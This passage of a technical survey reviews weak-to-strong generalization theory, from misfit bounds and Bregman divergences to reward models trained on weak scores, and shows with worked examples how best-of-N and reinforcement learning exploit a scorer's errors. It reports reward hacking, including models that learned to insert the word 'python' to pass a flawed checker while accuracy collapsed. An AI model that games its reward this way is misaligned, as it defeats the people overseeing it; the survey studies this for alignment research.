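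In Li and Cai's formula for the gain, only the average of the truth times the disagreement, f\*(x) · (w(x) − s(x)), can't be computed from the two models' outputs. A sample of true labels is enough to estimate this average.

### Tests on synthetic and molecular data

Charikar and colleagues first tested the bound on artificial tasks with known true values. A random five-layer network supplied the true representation, and each task was a random linear function of it. They pretrained a two-layer network as the weak model and an eight-layer network as the strong one. For each of 100 new tasks, they fitted the weak model to true values and the strong model to the weak model's outputs. The gain almost exactly equaled the misfit, whether the strong model had the true representation or only a learned approximation. This also held when they put a nonlinear function after the last layer, which makes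 V non-convex, a case the theorem does not cover.

They then swapped the two networks, so that the eight-layer one supervised the two-layer one. The misfit now matched the accuracy that the student lost. The same reversal happened without a swap when they cut pretraining from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 examples each. With so little data, the smaller network learned the better representation. So a large misfit can mean a large gain or a large loss, as in the coin-flip example, depending on which network has the better representation.

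The molecular experiments used real data to predict physical properties of molecules, such as solubility. The strong model was MolBERT, a pretrained 12-layer network, and the weak models were two-layer networks of various widths with very little pretraining. Here Charikar and colleagues also tried choosing among the students trained by different weak models. They picked the student with the smallest value of weak error minus misfit, since that is the theorem's upper bound on the student's error. These are the results on the Lipop dataset, averaged over three splits of the data.

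| Width of the weak model | Weak error − misfit | Student's true error |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.897 | 1.071 |
| 48 | 0.973 | 1.129 |
| 24 | 1.033 | 1.120 |
| 64 | 1.062 | 1.144 |
| 32 | 1.062 | 1.130 |
| 16 | 1.146 | 1.195 |
| 12 | 1.150 | 1.187 |
| 8 | 1.196 | 1.240 |

All eight true errors exceed weak error minus misfit, by 0.04 to 0.17. The inequality of Theorem 1 therefore fails in every row, and only the extra terms of the finite-sample version can account for the difference. The rule still picks the best student, trained by the weak model of width 96. Its lead over the next best is about 0.05, roughly the standard deviation across the three splits.

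The rule did less well on the ESOL and FreeSolv datasets. On ESOL it again picked the best student, but four of the eight supposed upper bounds were negative, so they can't be valid bounds on a squared error. On FreeSolv it picked the fourth-best student.

I think the rule's practical value is limited anyway.

Always choosing the widest weak model would have matched the rule's choice on Lipop and ESOL and improved on it on FreeSolv. The rule also requires the weak model's error. Measuring that error takes true labels, and anyone who has them can usually measure the students' errors directly.

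### Other losses

Classifiers output probabilities, and developers usually train them with cross-entropy loss rather than squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the theorem to a family of losses called Bregman divergences. Take a strictly convex function ψ and draw its tangent at y. The divergence D(x, y) is the height of ψ above that tangent at x:

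D(x, y) = ψ(x) − ψ(y) − ψ′(y)(x − y).

With ψ(x) = x² this is the squared difference, and with negative entropy as ψ it is the KL divergence. Every Bregman divergence has its own version of the identity in step 1 and of the projection argument. The result has the same form as before, with each term averaged over P:

D(truth, student) ≤ D(truth, supervisor) − D(student, supervisor).

For KL, the inequality also holds with error measured as cross-entropy, because cross-entropy and KL differ only by the entropy of the true labels, which is the same on both sides. The guarantee applies to loss, and accuracy may not improve.

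The order of the arguments now matters, because most Bregman divergences are not symmetric. The proof needs a student that minimizes reverse KL, KL(student ‖ supervisor), which puts the trained model first, as does the penalty KL(π ‖ π_ref) in reinforcement learning. Ordinary training on soft labels minimizes forward KL, KL(supervisor ‖ student). Suppose the supervisor gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The forward divergence is 0.144 nats and the reverse is 0.071, so reverse KL penalizes this student about half as much for being more confident than its supervisor.

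Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, independently prove the reverse KL inequality and explain why the argument fails for forward KL. Step 3 establishes the sign of the cross term for a tiny step towards the truth, and step 4 applies that sign to the whole distance. This is valid for squared error and reverse KL, where the cross term grows in proportion to the step. In forward KL, the cross term contains the logarithm of the new function, so its sign may change as the step grows.

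Convexity is a bigger problem for classifiers than for regression. A standard classifier passes a linear function through a sigmoid or softmax to get probabilities, and the average of two such classifiers generally doesn't have the same form. Mulgund and Pabbaraju avoid this problem by training a weighted average of k classifiers on top of the same representation. The bound then holds without convexity, with an extra error of order √(c/k) for c classes. Their experiments used k = 100, which is easily enough for two classes but not for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet image dataset.

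They tested this method on four text datasets, with the smallest GPT-2 model supervising three larger ones. Every student had a lower test loss than its supervisor, and the larger students had more misfit and lower loss. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, although the theorem makes it a lower bound. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute much of this to a failure of realizability, since even students trained on true labels kept a substantial loss. When they replaced the true labels with the predictions of the best strong model, the gain and the misfit agreed much better. This supports their explanation, but a developer needs the guarantee to hold for the true labels.

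Yao and colleagues keep the convexity condition but relax realizability and allow finite samples, with sampling terms that shrink as 1/√n. Their experiments compared reverse and forward KL on predicting which of two responses is more helpful or more harmless, a task close to reward modelling. Reverse KL gave the more accurate student in all 12 comparisons between GPT-2 models. With larger Qwen2.5 models, the advantage was only 0.07 to 0.22 percentage points. The advantage was much larger when they deliberately corrupted the labels. In one pairing with 30% of the labels swapped, the student reached 90.0% accuracy with reverse KL and 81.7% with forward KL, though each figure comes from a single run. With 50% swapped, the results were mixed, and Yao and colleagues warn that reverse KL can make a student overconfident in wrong answers.

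### Fitting weak labels too closely

An earlier paper from the same group, *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), bounds the gain from above. For classifiers with KL as the measure of error, the student's error and the supervisor's can differ by at most

K · √KL(supervisor ‖ student),

where K depends on the smallest probability that any of the models outputs. A student that disagrees very little with its supervisor can therefore be neither much better nor much worse. Training reduces this same disagreement, so pushing it too far removes the room for improvement.

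The bound is so loose numerically that it hardly restricts a real student. The group's later paper gives a smaller constant for the gain, √2 divided by the smallest output probability, and reports a smallest probability of 0.001 in its experiments. The constant is then about 1,400, which allows a gain of 0.1 nats with a disagreement of only five billionths of a nat.

The experiments are better evidence for the warning. Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia students on a weak model's judgments of which response was more harmless. As the number of epochs (passes through the data) increased, the students' accuracy fell towards their supervisors'. The largest GPT-2 model eventually scored below its supervisor, the smallest GPT-2 model, which scored 90.95%. A perfect imitator would also have scored 90.95%, so the student probably also fitted peculiarities of its 4,000 training examples.

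This is consistent with Theorem 1, which requires training to run to the minimum, because V in the theorem excludes some of the supervisor's mistakes, so no amount of training can reproduce them. If V contains the supervisor's function, the exact minimizer is a copy of the supervisor, and both the misfit and the gain are zero. A large network that adjusts many of its weights may come close to this case. Early stopping or regularization, which penalizes complicated functions, then has to keep the student from copying the supervisor's mistakes. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove for a form of linear regression that a student can beat its supervisor by making up for the supervisor's lack of regularization.

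### Dropping convexity and realizability

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, remove both conditions by treating the supervisor and the student as random. Each depends on the data and on chance events in training, and the inequality holds on average over these as well as over inputs. Instead of proving that the cross term in step 1 has the right sign, they bound its size. For squared error, this adds the following residual to the right-hand side of the misfit inequality:

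2 · √(student's error) · √(E[(s − w̄)²]).

Here w̄ is the probability-weighted average output of all the weak supervisors that could have produced this student. If the student matches that average on every input, the residual is zero and the student improves by at least the expected misfit. This makes sense if weak supervisors differ partly by chance, because averaging cancels some of their individual errors. Xu and colleagues prove that in one regression model, the residual goes to zero as the student grows, while the misfit settles at a positive value.

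The condition is hard to check elsewhere, because developers have one supervisor and can't compute the average over all the others they might have had. It is also empty if the supervisor can be identified exactly from the trained student, because the average then includes only that supervisor and the student can match it only by copying it. Xu and colleagues also keep the one requirement that all of these results share, which is that the student's training inputs and the test inputs come from the same distribution.

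## Proofs about reward models trained on weak labels

A reward model is a function that outputs a number, so the misfit bound already applies to one trained on weak scores. Two papers from 2026 come closer to reward optimization. In one, the strong model generates the responses that the weak model scores. The other is an analysis of training pipelines that include reinforcement learning. The proofs in both still assume a fixed distribution of responses, and neither paper gives a bound on the true reward of an optimized policy.

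### Learning one component of a reward

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, represent a prompt and its response together as a vector x of d numbers. The true reward is a sum of K components, one for each task:

r\*(x) = r₁(θ₁·x) + … + r_K(θ_K·x).

Each θ is a vector of length 1 that specifies a direction. The product θ·x measures how far x extends in that direction, and each component depends on x only through this number. For example, one component might reward correct arithmetic and another a polite tone. To learn a component, a network first has to find its direction.

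The weak model is a small network specialized in one of the tasks, the target. Its neurons point almost exactly along the target direction θ, and its output is close to the target component on average. The strong model is a larger network with a separate group of neurons for each task. Pretraining gives it a subspace V that contains θ and has only s dimensions, far fewer than d, but doesn't identify which direction in V is θ.

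A neuron's alignment is the cosine of the angle between its direction and θ, so an alignment of 1 means the neuron points in the direction of θ. A random direction in V typically has an alignment of around 1/√s, or 0.09 when s is 128. Algorithm 1 in the paper raises the alignment by repeating four steps.

1. The strong model supplies an input x, drawn from a distribution μ.
2. The weak model scores x, and the algorithm clips the score to a narrow range around zero.
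3. The algorithm replaces the clipped score r with r·eʳ.
4. Each neuron of the strong model moves slightly in the direction that increases the product of the strong model's output and the transformed score. The algorithm then rescales the neuron's direction to length 1.

The third step makes the direction much easier to find. Awano and Suzuki assume that the target component is a polynomial whose lowest-order part, in an expansion suited to Gaussian inputs, has degree p above 2. Without the transformation, the average update to a neuron with alignment z is proportional to z^(p−1). With p = 4 and z = 0.09, z^(p−1) is about 0.0007, so the neuron barely moves at first. The transformation gives r·eʳ = r + r² + …, and r² has a part of degree 2, so the average update becomes proportional to z itself.

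By Theorem 1, s^(3/2) weakly scored inputs, apart from logarithmic factors, are enough for a constant fraction of the target neurons to reach an alignment of 1 − ε, with ε of order 1/√s. This rate doesn't depend on the full dimension d. For s = 128 the formula gives about 1,450 inputs, while the corresponding formula for training the weak model, with d = 1,024 and p = 4, gives more than 100 million. Both formulas leave out constants, so only the contrast between the two figures means much. In a simulation with these dimensions, the target neurons that started with a suitable alignment reached an alignment of about 0.95 within 10,000 steps.

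If every input lay in V, the known rate for a problem of this kind would be of order s. The extra factor of √s comes from the few inputs outside V. Each one can move a neuron a long way, so the proof needs smaller steps.

In Theorem 1, the error ε can't go below the largest of three numbers: the weak model's average error, the misalignment of its neurons, and the share of inputs that belong to other tasks. So the theorem doesn't show that the student becomes better than its supervisor at the target task. Awano and Suzuki count the student as stronger because it learns the target direction while keeping what it had learned about the other tasks, which the weak model never learned.

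Their Proposition 2 covers this second part. A neuron for another task loses little of its alignment with its own direction if three conditions hold. The neuron must have little overlap with V at the start. The other task must have more neurons than the target task, a smaller weight in the reward, or both. The target component must be an even function, because otherwise the transformed score would contain a part of degree 1, which would pull the other neurons towards θ at every step.

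### The strong model supplies the inputs

Awano and Suzuki also analyze ordinary supervised fine-tuning with noisy labels from the exact target component. They prove that it pulls neurons for similar tasks to the target direction, so the strong model forgets those tasks before it learns the target. In the simulation, neurons for the second task reached an alignment of about 0.8 with the wrong direction under this method, but stayed at about 1.0 with their own direction under weak supervision.

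The weakly supervised student's advantage over the fine-tuning baseline comes from the choice of inputs and the transformation of the scores, not from weak labels being better than true ones. The baseline draws its inputs evenly from all d dimensions and leaves the labels untransformed, while the student gets inputs from V and transformed scores. A supervisor that scored the same inputs with the exact target component would satisfy the theorem's assumptions at least as well as the weak model does.

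The choice of inputs also brings this theorem closer to reinforcement learning than the earlier ones. Awano and Suzuki describe μ as the distribution of responses that the strong model generates when asked about the target task. Nearly all of μ must lie in V, with a share much smaller than 1/√s left for other tasks. But μ comes from pretraining and stays fixed throughout training. The updates change how the strong network scores a response but don't affect which responses it generates.

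Even this limited use of the strong model's own responses requires an extra assumption. The weak model's average error is measured on inputs spread over all d dimensions, but training uses inputs concentrated in V, where a small average error isn't guaranteed. The proof therefore assumes that every neuron of the weak model points almost exactly along θ. The weak model's output then depends almost entirely on θ·x, which has the same Gaussian distribution for both sets of inputs. Awano and Suzuki note that the bound fails if even one neuron violates this condition. A developer who uses a weak scorer on new responses would need some comparable reason to trust its scores.

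Algorithm 1 also doesn't produce a complete reward model. The theorem covers the directions of the first-layer neurons but not how the second layer should combine them. The standard way to fit the second layer would be regression on the weak model's scores. Those scores contain no information about the other tasks, so the regression would drive the weights of the other neurons to zero, and the preserved features would contribute nothing to the reward. Awano and Suzuki suggest penalising movement of the second layer away from its starting point, by analogy with the KL penalty in language model training, but they don't analyse this penalty.

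### A bound that rises with misfit

Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) study four pipelines in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*. In each, the weak model learns from human preferences and then relabels a second set of comparisons, and the strong model learns from the new labels. The pipelines differ in whether each model learns by supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Osooli and colleagues prove a bound on the strong model's error to connect these pipelines with misfit theory.

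Write r\_w for the weak model's estimate of the reward and r\_s for the strong model's. The bound uses three averages:

- R\_w, the average of (r\* − r\_w)², is the weak model's error;
- R\_s, the average of (r\* − r\_s)², is the strong model's error;
- M, the average of (r\_s − r\_w)², is the misfit.

All three run over prompts from a fixed distribution and responses from the weak policy. The bound is

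R\_s ≤ (√R\_w + √M)².

More misfit makes this bound worse, while more misfit improves the bound of Charikar and colleagues, R\_s ≤ R\_w − M. Both start from the same identity,

R\_s = R\_w − M − 2C, where C is the average of (r\* − r\_s)(r\_s − r\_w).

C is the cross term from the projection proof. It can't be negative in that proof, because the student is the closest function to the supervisor in a convex set that also contains the truth. Osooli and colleagues don't make these assumptions. A policy trained by reinforcement learning need not be a projection of the weak model's scores, so C can have either sign. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality still limits its size to √(R\_s · M), and they get their bound by setting C to the most negative value within that limit.

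An example with a single response shows the difference. Suppose the response's true reward is 0 and the weak model gives it 0.2, so R\_w is 0.04. A strong model whose reward differs from the weak model's by 0.1 has a misfit of 0.01. If the strong model gives the response 0.1, which is closer to the true reward, C is 0.01 and its error is 0.01. If it gives 0.3, which is further away, C is −0.03 and its error is 0.09. The bound of Osooli and colleagues is 0.09 in both cases. The error in the second case equals this bound, so the bound can't be improved without further assumptions. The projection bound would be 0.03, which the error in the second case exceeds.

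The new bound is never smaller than the weak model's own error, and it is smallest when the strong model copies the weak one, so it can't show that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred. It does guarantee that a strong model whose scores stay close to the weak model's can't be much less accurate than the weak model. The bound is an application of the triangle inequality for root-mean-square distances, so it holds for any training method, including pipelines with reinforcement learning.

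The limit on the damage applies only to the weak policy's responses, which is why Osooli and colleagues call R\_s an off-policy risk. Users of the strong model see the strong policy's responses, which may be quite different. The inequality would still hold if all three averages were taken over those responses, but R\_w would then be the weak model's error on the strong policy's output, which the developer doesn't know. That error could grow during training if the strong policy learned to produce responses that the weak model overrates. Even a small R\_s on the strong policy's responses would only mean that the scores were accurate, and bounding regret would still require a separate argument.

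The quantities that Osooli and colleagues compute also differ from those in the bound. They split R\_w and M into biases, variances and covariances, which they estimate from each model's confidence that one response is better than another. They use the weak model's confidence in the response that humans preferred in place of the true reward. The computed bound may be a useful diagnostic, but it does not guarantee anything about the true reward.

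### Where other theories find the gain

Other proofs do not use convex projections or neighbouring inputs. They differ mainly in their explanation of why the student does not reproduce some of its supervisor's errors.

Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, study a case where the weak classifier is barely better than chance, the strong model can represent it exactly, and training fits every pseudolabel. Unlike in the misfit theory, the strong model doesn't have to become a copy of the weak one, because it has more features than training examples and many functions fit the same labels. Training selects the function with the smallest weights. This favours the features that vary most, which in the strong model include the true one, and spreads the label errors thinly over a very large number of other features, so that they mostly cancel on new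 inputs.

The student's score on a new input is λ times the true signal plus random noise of size 1, and its accuracy is

1/2 + arctan(λ)/π.

The student is right 53% of the time when λ = 0.1 and about 97% of the time when λ = 10. Wu and Sahai prove that, as the problem grows, λ goes to infinity if there are enough weak labels and to zero if there are too few. But they expect the student to start imitating its supervisor once the labelled examples far outnumber the student's features.

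Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, consider a supervisor whose features are good enough for the task, but which learned from a small number of noisy labels. Its errors are then mostly noise. Suppose the supervisor uses d\_w feature dimensions and trained on n labels, while the student uses d\_s dimensions and trains on N pseudolabels. If they share d\_both dimensions, the noise in the student's predictions is proportional to

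d\_both/n + (d\_s/N) · (d\_w − d\_both)/n,

compared with d\_w/n for the supervisor. The student inherits the noise in the shared dimensions and averages out most of the rest. With d\_w = 100, d\_s = 20, d\_both = 10, n = 1,000 and N = 10,000, the noise falls from 0.1 to about 0.01. Dong and colleagues give the example of recognizing a car's brand, where one model relies on the body design and the other on the logo. Mistakes about the design then look like random noise to a model that uses the logo. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for linear regression, where the student inherits its supervisor's noise only in a small subspace that contains the signal.

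*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) instead compares the student with a ceiling model, which is the same strong model trained on true labels. The gap between them depends on the overlap between what the weak model's main features miss and what the strong model's main features capture. The student reproduces the weak model's errors that fall in this overlap. It doesn't reproduce errors outside its own main features, even if it fits those errors perfectly on the training data. A developer can estimate the overlap without labels for the task, and in experiments the overlap predicted which model pairs would do well.

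Weak-to-strong generalization doesn't require pretraining. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, give the student and supervisor random features and train only the top layer. The student outperforms its supervisor because it has many more features and stops training before it has fitted the supervisor's errors. At best, the student's error scales as the square of its supervisor's, and *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) identifies regimes that reach this limit and others with no gain. The student that Wu and Sahai analyse can beat its supervisor without early stopping, even though it fits every pseudolabel.

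Two earlier papers let the student's features change during training, as Awano and Suzuki do. Besides their result on regularization, Moniri and Hassani analyse a single training step of a nonlinear model that already encodes the direction of a second task. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, the supervisor is a linear convolutional network and the student is a nonlinear one that can learn signals the supervisor can't use.

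| Theory | Source of the gain | Labels | Inputs | Does training change the input distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Sahai | Errors spread over many minor features | Classes | Fixed Gaussian distribution | No |
| Medvedev and colleagues | More random features, early stopping | Numbers | Fixed distribution | No |
| Dong and colleagues | Noise averages out in features the models don't share | Numbers | Fixed distribution | No |
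| Xue and colleagues | Some errors lie outside the student's main features | Numbers | Fixed distribution | No |
| Moniri and Hassani (nonlinear case) | Student keeps a direction known from pretraining | Numbers | Fixed distribution | No |
| *From Linear to Nonlinear* | Student learns signals too hard for the supervisor | Classes | Fixed distribution | No |
| Awano and Suzuki | Student knows a subspace that contains the target direction | Transformed numbers | Strong model's responses, from a fixed distribution | No |

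Wu and Sahai mention the restriction. They compare their setting to training on model-generated synthetic data, but assume that their unlabelled examples come from the true distribution.

### Theorems in which the inputs do change

Some results from 2026 allow a model to change the inputs it is trained or judged on, but so far they rely on feedback that is correct, or correct apart from random noise.

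*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) analyses online RLHF, in which each round's policy helps to generate the responses for the next comparisons. Under its assumptions, the total regret stays below a fixed bound regardless of the number of rounds. This is partly because the policy can't move far. If all rewards lie between −B and B, the KL penalty with weight β keeps the probability of each response within a factor of e^(2B/β) of its original value, or about 7.4 when B equals β. It is also because the comparisons reflect the true reward, so more of them improve the estimate of it. More comparisons from a weak supervisor with systematic errors would instead improve the estimate of the supervisor's scores, including those errors.

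*Verify to Amplify* (2026) goes further by training a verifier while it checks other models' output and letting its mistakes change what those models produce next. It also proves that this interaction can be necessary, since training only on transcripts collected under a perfect verifier may take significantly more samples. However, an oracle defines which verdicts are correct, so the theorem has no weak supervisor in the sense used here.

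Training methods have advanced beyond what the theorems cover. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares the probabilities that a small model gives, before and after reinforcement learning, to each token (a word or part of a word) in the strong student's own responses. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities serves as the reward. The method improved stronger students in experiments, but it can fail when the small model's improvement isn't meaningful on the student's responses.

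A proposition in *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) helps explain why a general guarantee is hard to get. It concerns a small change that, for a fixed partial response, moves the student's next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's. The change reduces the KL divergence from the teacher whenever the two disagree. Its effect on the expected reward depends on the covariance, under the student's probabilities, between how much more the teacher favours a token than the student does and how likely the student is to succeed after choosing it. Like the cross term C, this covariance can be positive or negative.

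Suppose a student starts proofs in one of two ways, each half the time. It finishes 90% of proofs after the first start and 60% after the second, so its success rate is 75%. A weaker teacher may prefer the second start, perhaps because it can't finish proofs that begin the first way. If the teacher chooses the second start 80% of the time and the student learns to choose it equally often, the student's success rate falls to 66%.

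## Which assumptions fail when the strong model searches for high scores

Suppose a weak scorer grades responses to a single prompt, and the reference policy produces three types of response.

| Type | Share of responses | True reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 39.9% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Exploit | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |

The exploits are worthless responses that the scorer rates above all others. They are its only mistakes, so its average squared error under the reference policy is 0.001. A strong student that copied these scores would be almost exact by the standards of fixed-label training.

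Best-of-N returns an exploit whenever the N candidates include one, and it returns a poor response only when all N are poor. It therefore returns a good response with probability 0.999^N − 0.6^N, and the average true reward is 0.8 times this probability.

| N | Average score | Average true reward | Share of exploits among returned responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 1% |
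| 100 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.29 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 0.999 | 0.005 | 99% |

Choosing among ten candidates raises the true reward from 0.32 to 0.79, close to the 0.8 that a perfect scorer would reach. The true reward peaks at 12 candidates and then falls. Beyond about 900 candidates, best-of-N gives a lower true reward than a single draw from the reference policy, although the average score is still rising.

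The theorems on weak-to-strong generalization don't contradict this result, because they rely on assumptions that a search for high scores can break. The theorems use seven such assumptions in total, though none uses all seven.

### A fixed input distribution

In the theorems of both Lang and colleagues and Charikar and colleagues, one distribution of inputs defines every quantity.

Search replaces this distribution with another, so the assumption fails. In the example, the average squared error on the returned responses equals the share that are exploits, which reaches 0.63 at N = 1,000. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of deep learning theory, defines the reward-model generalization gap as the mismatch between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the optimized policy's responses.

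The change is also more harmful than an ordinary change of data. If the film-review rule were applied to reviews from another website, it might become more or less accurate, since the new reviewers don't know the rule. But best-of-N picks the response with the highest score, and some scores are high by mistake, so it tends to return responses that the scorer overrates.

The prompts still come from a fixed collection, so only the responses change. A developer can refit the reward model on responses from the new policy, and the theorems then apply to those responses, but they stop applying once training on the refitted model changes the policy again. Search requires a guarantee about one function, the scorer, under every distribution that the policy might reach, whereas the finite-sample theorems cover every function that the student might learn, but under only one distribution.

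In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic scorers for reinforcement learning. Almost all the error rates they found were measured on fixed sets of outputs, even though a scorer's errors shift as the policy improves.

### Samples that don't depend on the learner

The finite-sample version of the misfit bound assumes that the training inputs are drawn independently. Xu and colleagues let the student depend on its supervisor in any way, but they still evaluate both models on a test input that is independent of them.

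Best-of-N partly meets this requirement. The N candidates are independent draws from the reference policy, so the scorer's average error over them is a fair estimate of its error in general. Its error on the returned response can't be estimated this way, because the scores determine which candidate is returned.

Choosing the candidate with the highest score can mislead even when the scorer's errors are random and average zero. If 100 equally good candidates are scored with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score will exceed the true reward by about 0.25 on average. The choice does no harm here because the candidates are equally good, but a developer who trusted the winning score would overestimate the result.

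The assumption weakens under best-of-N and fails under reinforcement learning, where even the candidates depend on the scorer because every update changes which responses the policy produces next.

### A supervisor that is usually right

Both theorems of Lang and colleagues require the supervisor to mislabel less than half of the labelled inputs in each true class. The example easily meets this condition under the reference policy. But at N = 1,000, about 63% of the returned responses are exploits, so the scorer is wrong about most of the responses it selects.

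The condition fails much earlier for one of the two classes, worthless responses. If a score above 0.5 counts as the label "good", then 62% of the worthless responses that best-of-N returns at N = 10 are exploits, which have the wrong label. Best-of-N returns a worthless response only 1.6% of the time at this N, and the true reward is still near its peak. When the condition fails, the guarantee no longer applies, but the outcome may still be good.

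A weaker condition carries over to reinforcement learning if the scorer's errors are random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse a common method in which the policy answers each prompt several times and the scorer passes or fails each answer. Training then makes the answers with above-average scores more probable. Let p be the probability of a wrong answer, and let J be the share of right answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass. In the simplest version of their model, p changes at the rate

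dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. Everything on the right except J is positive, so p falls towards zero whenever J is above zero, provided the policy sometimes answers correctly at the start. A scorer that passes 40% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones has a J of 0.3. It mislabels most of the right answers, which violates the condition of Lang and colleagues, but in this model it only makes learning slower.

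The result depends on every wrong answer having the same chance of passing. In the three-type example, the scorer passes all the good responses and only about one in 600 of the worthless ones, so J is 0.998. But the only worthless responses that pass are the exploits. As a policy produces more exploits, a larger share of its worthless responses passes, and J falls.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using an automatic checker with deliberate errors. Random errors mostly delayed learning. In another run, the checker also passed any answer that contained the word "python". The models learned to write code-like text with an arbitrary number at the end, and their accuracy fell to near zero.

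A further test shows how little a checker's average error rate can predict about the result of training. The original checker passed wrong answers that were close enough to the right one, whether too high or too low. Egashira and colleagues then changed it to pass wrong answers on only one side. The new checker made fewer mistakes on any given set of answers, but training with it gave worse results, perhaps because it pushed the models towards consistent over- or underestimates. Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude from their wider survey that the structure of a scorer's errors matters more than their rate.

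Scoring responses only as pass or fail would remove the harm in the three-type example, because an exploit would tie with the good responses. Best-of-N with random tie-breaking would then pick an exploit in about 0.25% of the cases where any candidate passed, however large N was. The "python" result shows that pass/fail scoring doesn't always prevent the harm in reinforcement learning. The models in that experiment initially solved about a fifth of the problems, so an answer with the trigger word was roughly five times as likely to pass as an honest attempt.

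### Inputs without labels

Theorem 4.2 of Lang and colleagues is about inputs that the supervisor leaves unlabelled. A scorer gives every response a number, so there are no such inputs for the theorem to apply to. The assumption is therefore no longer useful, though it isn't false.

This is still a loss, because leaving an input unlabelled is one way for a weak supervisor to avoid mistakes. The film-review rule gives no label to 94% of reviews. Suppose a developer turned it into a score by subtracting the number of times "horrible" occurs from the number of times "incredible" does. Most reviews would get 0, and the highest score would go to a text that repeated "incredible" from beginning to end. Such a text is unlikely to appear among real reviews, so the rule's accuracy on them would not reveal the problem.

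If a scorer could decline to grade responses that it can't judge, the developer would still have to assign them a reward, because training needs a number for every response. A low reward would discourage these responses, including any that are too good for the weak supervisor to recognize. A reward near the average would leave their probability roughly unchanged, and the policy would learn little from them.

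### A penalty for disagreement

In fixed-label training, the student makes a prediction, and the loss measures how far the prediction is from the supervisor's label. This assumption fails whenever a policy directly maximizes a score, because the policy is trained to get a high score rather than to predict the score, and a mistake that raises the score isn't penalized.

In the three-type example, a policy has a much stronger incentive to exploit the weak scorer's mistakes than a student has to copy them. A student that has learned the right score for every response, including 0 for the exploits, has an average squared disagreement with the weak scorer of 0.001, so copying the mistakes as well would reduce its loss by only 0.001. A policy that always gives good responses has an average score of 0.8, and switching to exploits would raise it to 1. This gain of 0.2 is 200 times as large, and it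 stays the same however rare the mistakes are, while the student's gain from copying them shrinks as they become rarer.

The expansion proofs also depend on penalizing mistakes on the correctly labelled neighbours of a wrongly labelled input. A policy can produce an exploit without producing its neighbours, so the neighbours' correct scores may never affect the policy.

The KL penalty in reinforcement learning is only a partial substitute, because it charges for distance from the reference policy and not for error. The policy that maximizes the penalized score has a standard formula, which *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* uses to recover a reward from a pair of models:

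π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp( r̂(x, y)/β ).

Applied to the example, this formula gives the following results.

| β | Share of exploits | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 0.79 |
| 0.05 | 12% | 0.70 |
| 0.03 | 66% | 0.27 |
| 0.02 | 98% | 0.01 |

Exploits become more common than good responses once β falls below about 0.033. A strong penalty prevents this, but it would equally suppress an exceptionally good response that was just as rare, because the penalty depends only on the responses' probabilities.

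### Errors that are hard to copy

Both main theories explain the student's gain by its inability to reproduce the supervisor's errors, which it would have to match across all the inputs where they occur. This difficulty no longer protects a strong model that searches for high scores, because the model needs only one response that the scorer overrates. A more capable policy may even be able to produce more kinds of exploit, but Gao and colleagues found that overoptimization, measured as the gap between proxy and true reward, was very similar across policy sizes.

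Fitting a strong reward model to the weak scores first doesn't solve the problem, because the policy can then exploit the reward model's errors instead of the supervisor's. Some of these may be errors the supervisor didn't make. In the two-input example for the misfit bound, the student halved the average error but overrated a rare input that the supervisor had scored exactly.

Part of the assumption still holds, because the policy still has to find the exploit. Best-of-N returns an exploit only if the reference policy produces one. In Rad and colleagues' model, reinforcement learning can't create a kind of response that starts with zero probability.

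Even an exploit that the policy sometimes produces may disappear during training. Egashira and colleagues repeated their experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers, each appearing in roughly 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. They compared the true accuracy of answers with and without each phrase. Common phrases led to collapse if the answers containing them were less accurate, and to a plateau below full accuracy if those answers were more accurate. Rarer phrases found in less accurate answers became rarer still and did no damage.

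The policy's tendency to generalize helps explain these results. The models learned a pattern of behaviour that went with the trigger word, such as writing code, rather than just inserting the word into otherwise unchanged answers. The effect on accuracy depended on the pattern. This tendency is loosely analogous to robustness in the expansion proofs, where a student can't treat one input differently from its neighbours, but no theorem so far uses it to bound true reward.

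### A predictor from a convex class

The misfit bound treats training as a projection onto a convex set. For policies, this assumption holds up better than one might expect.

The set of all policies is convex because two policies can be averaged by tossing a coin for each prompt to decide which one responds. A single network may not be able to represent this average exactly. Mulgund and Pabbaraju solved the same problem for classifiers by training a weighted average of several classifiers.

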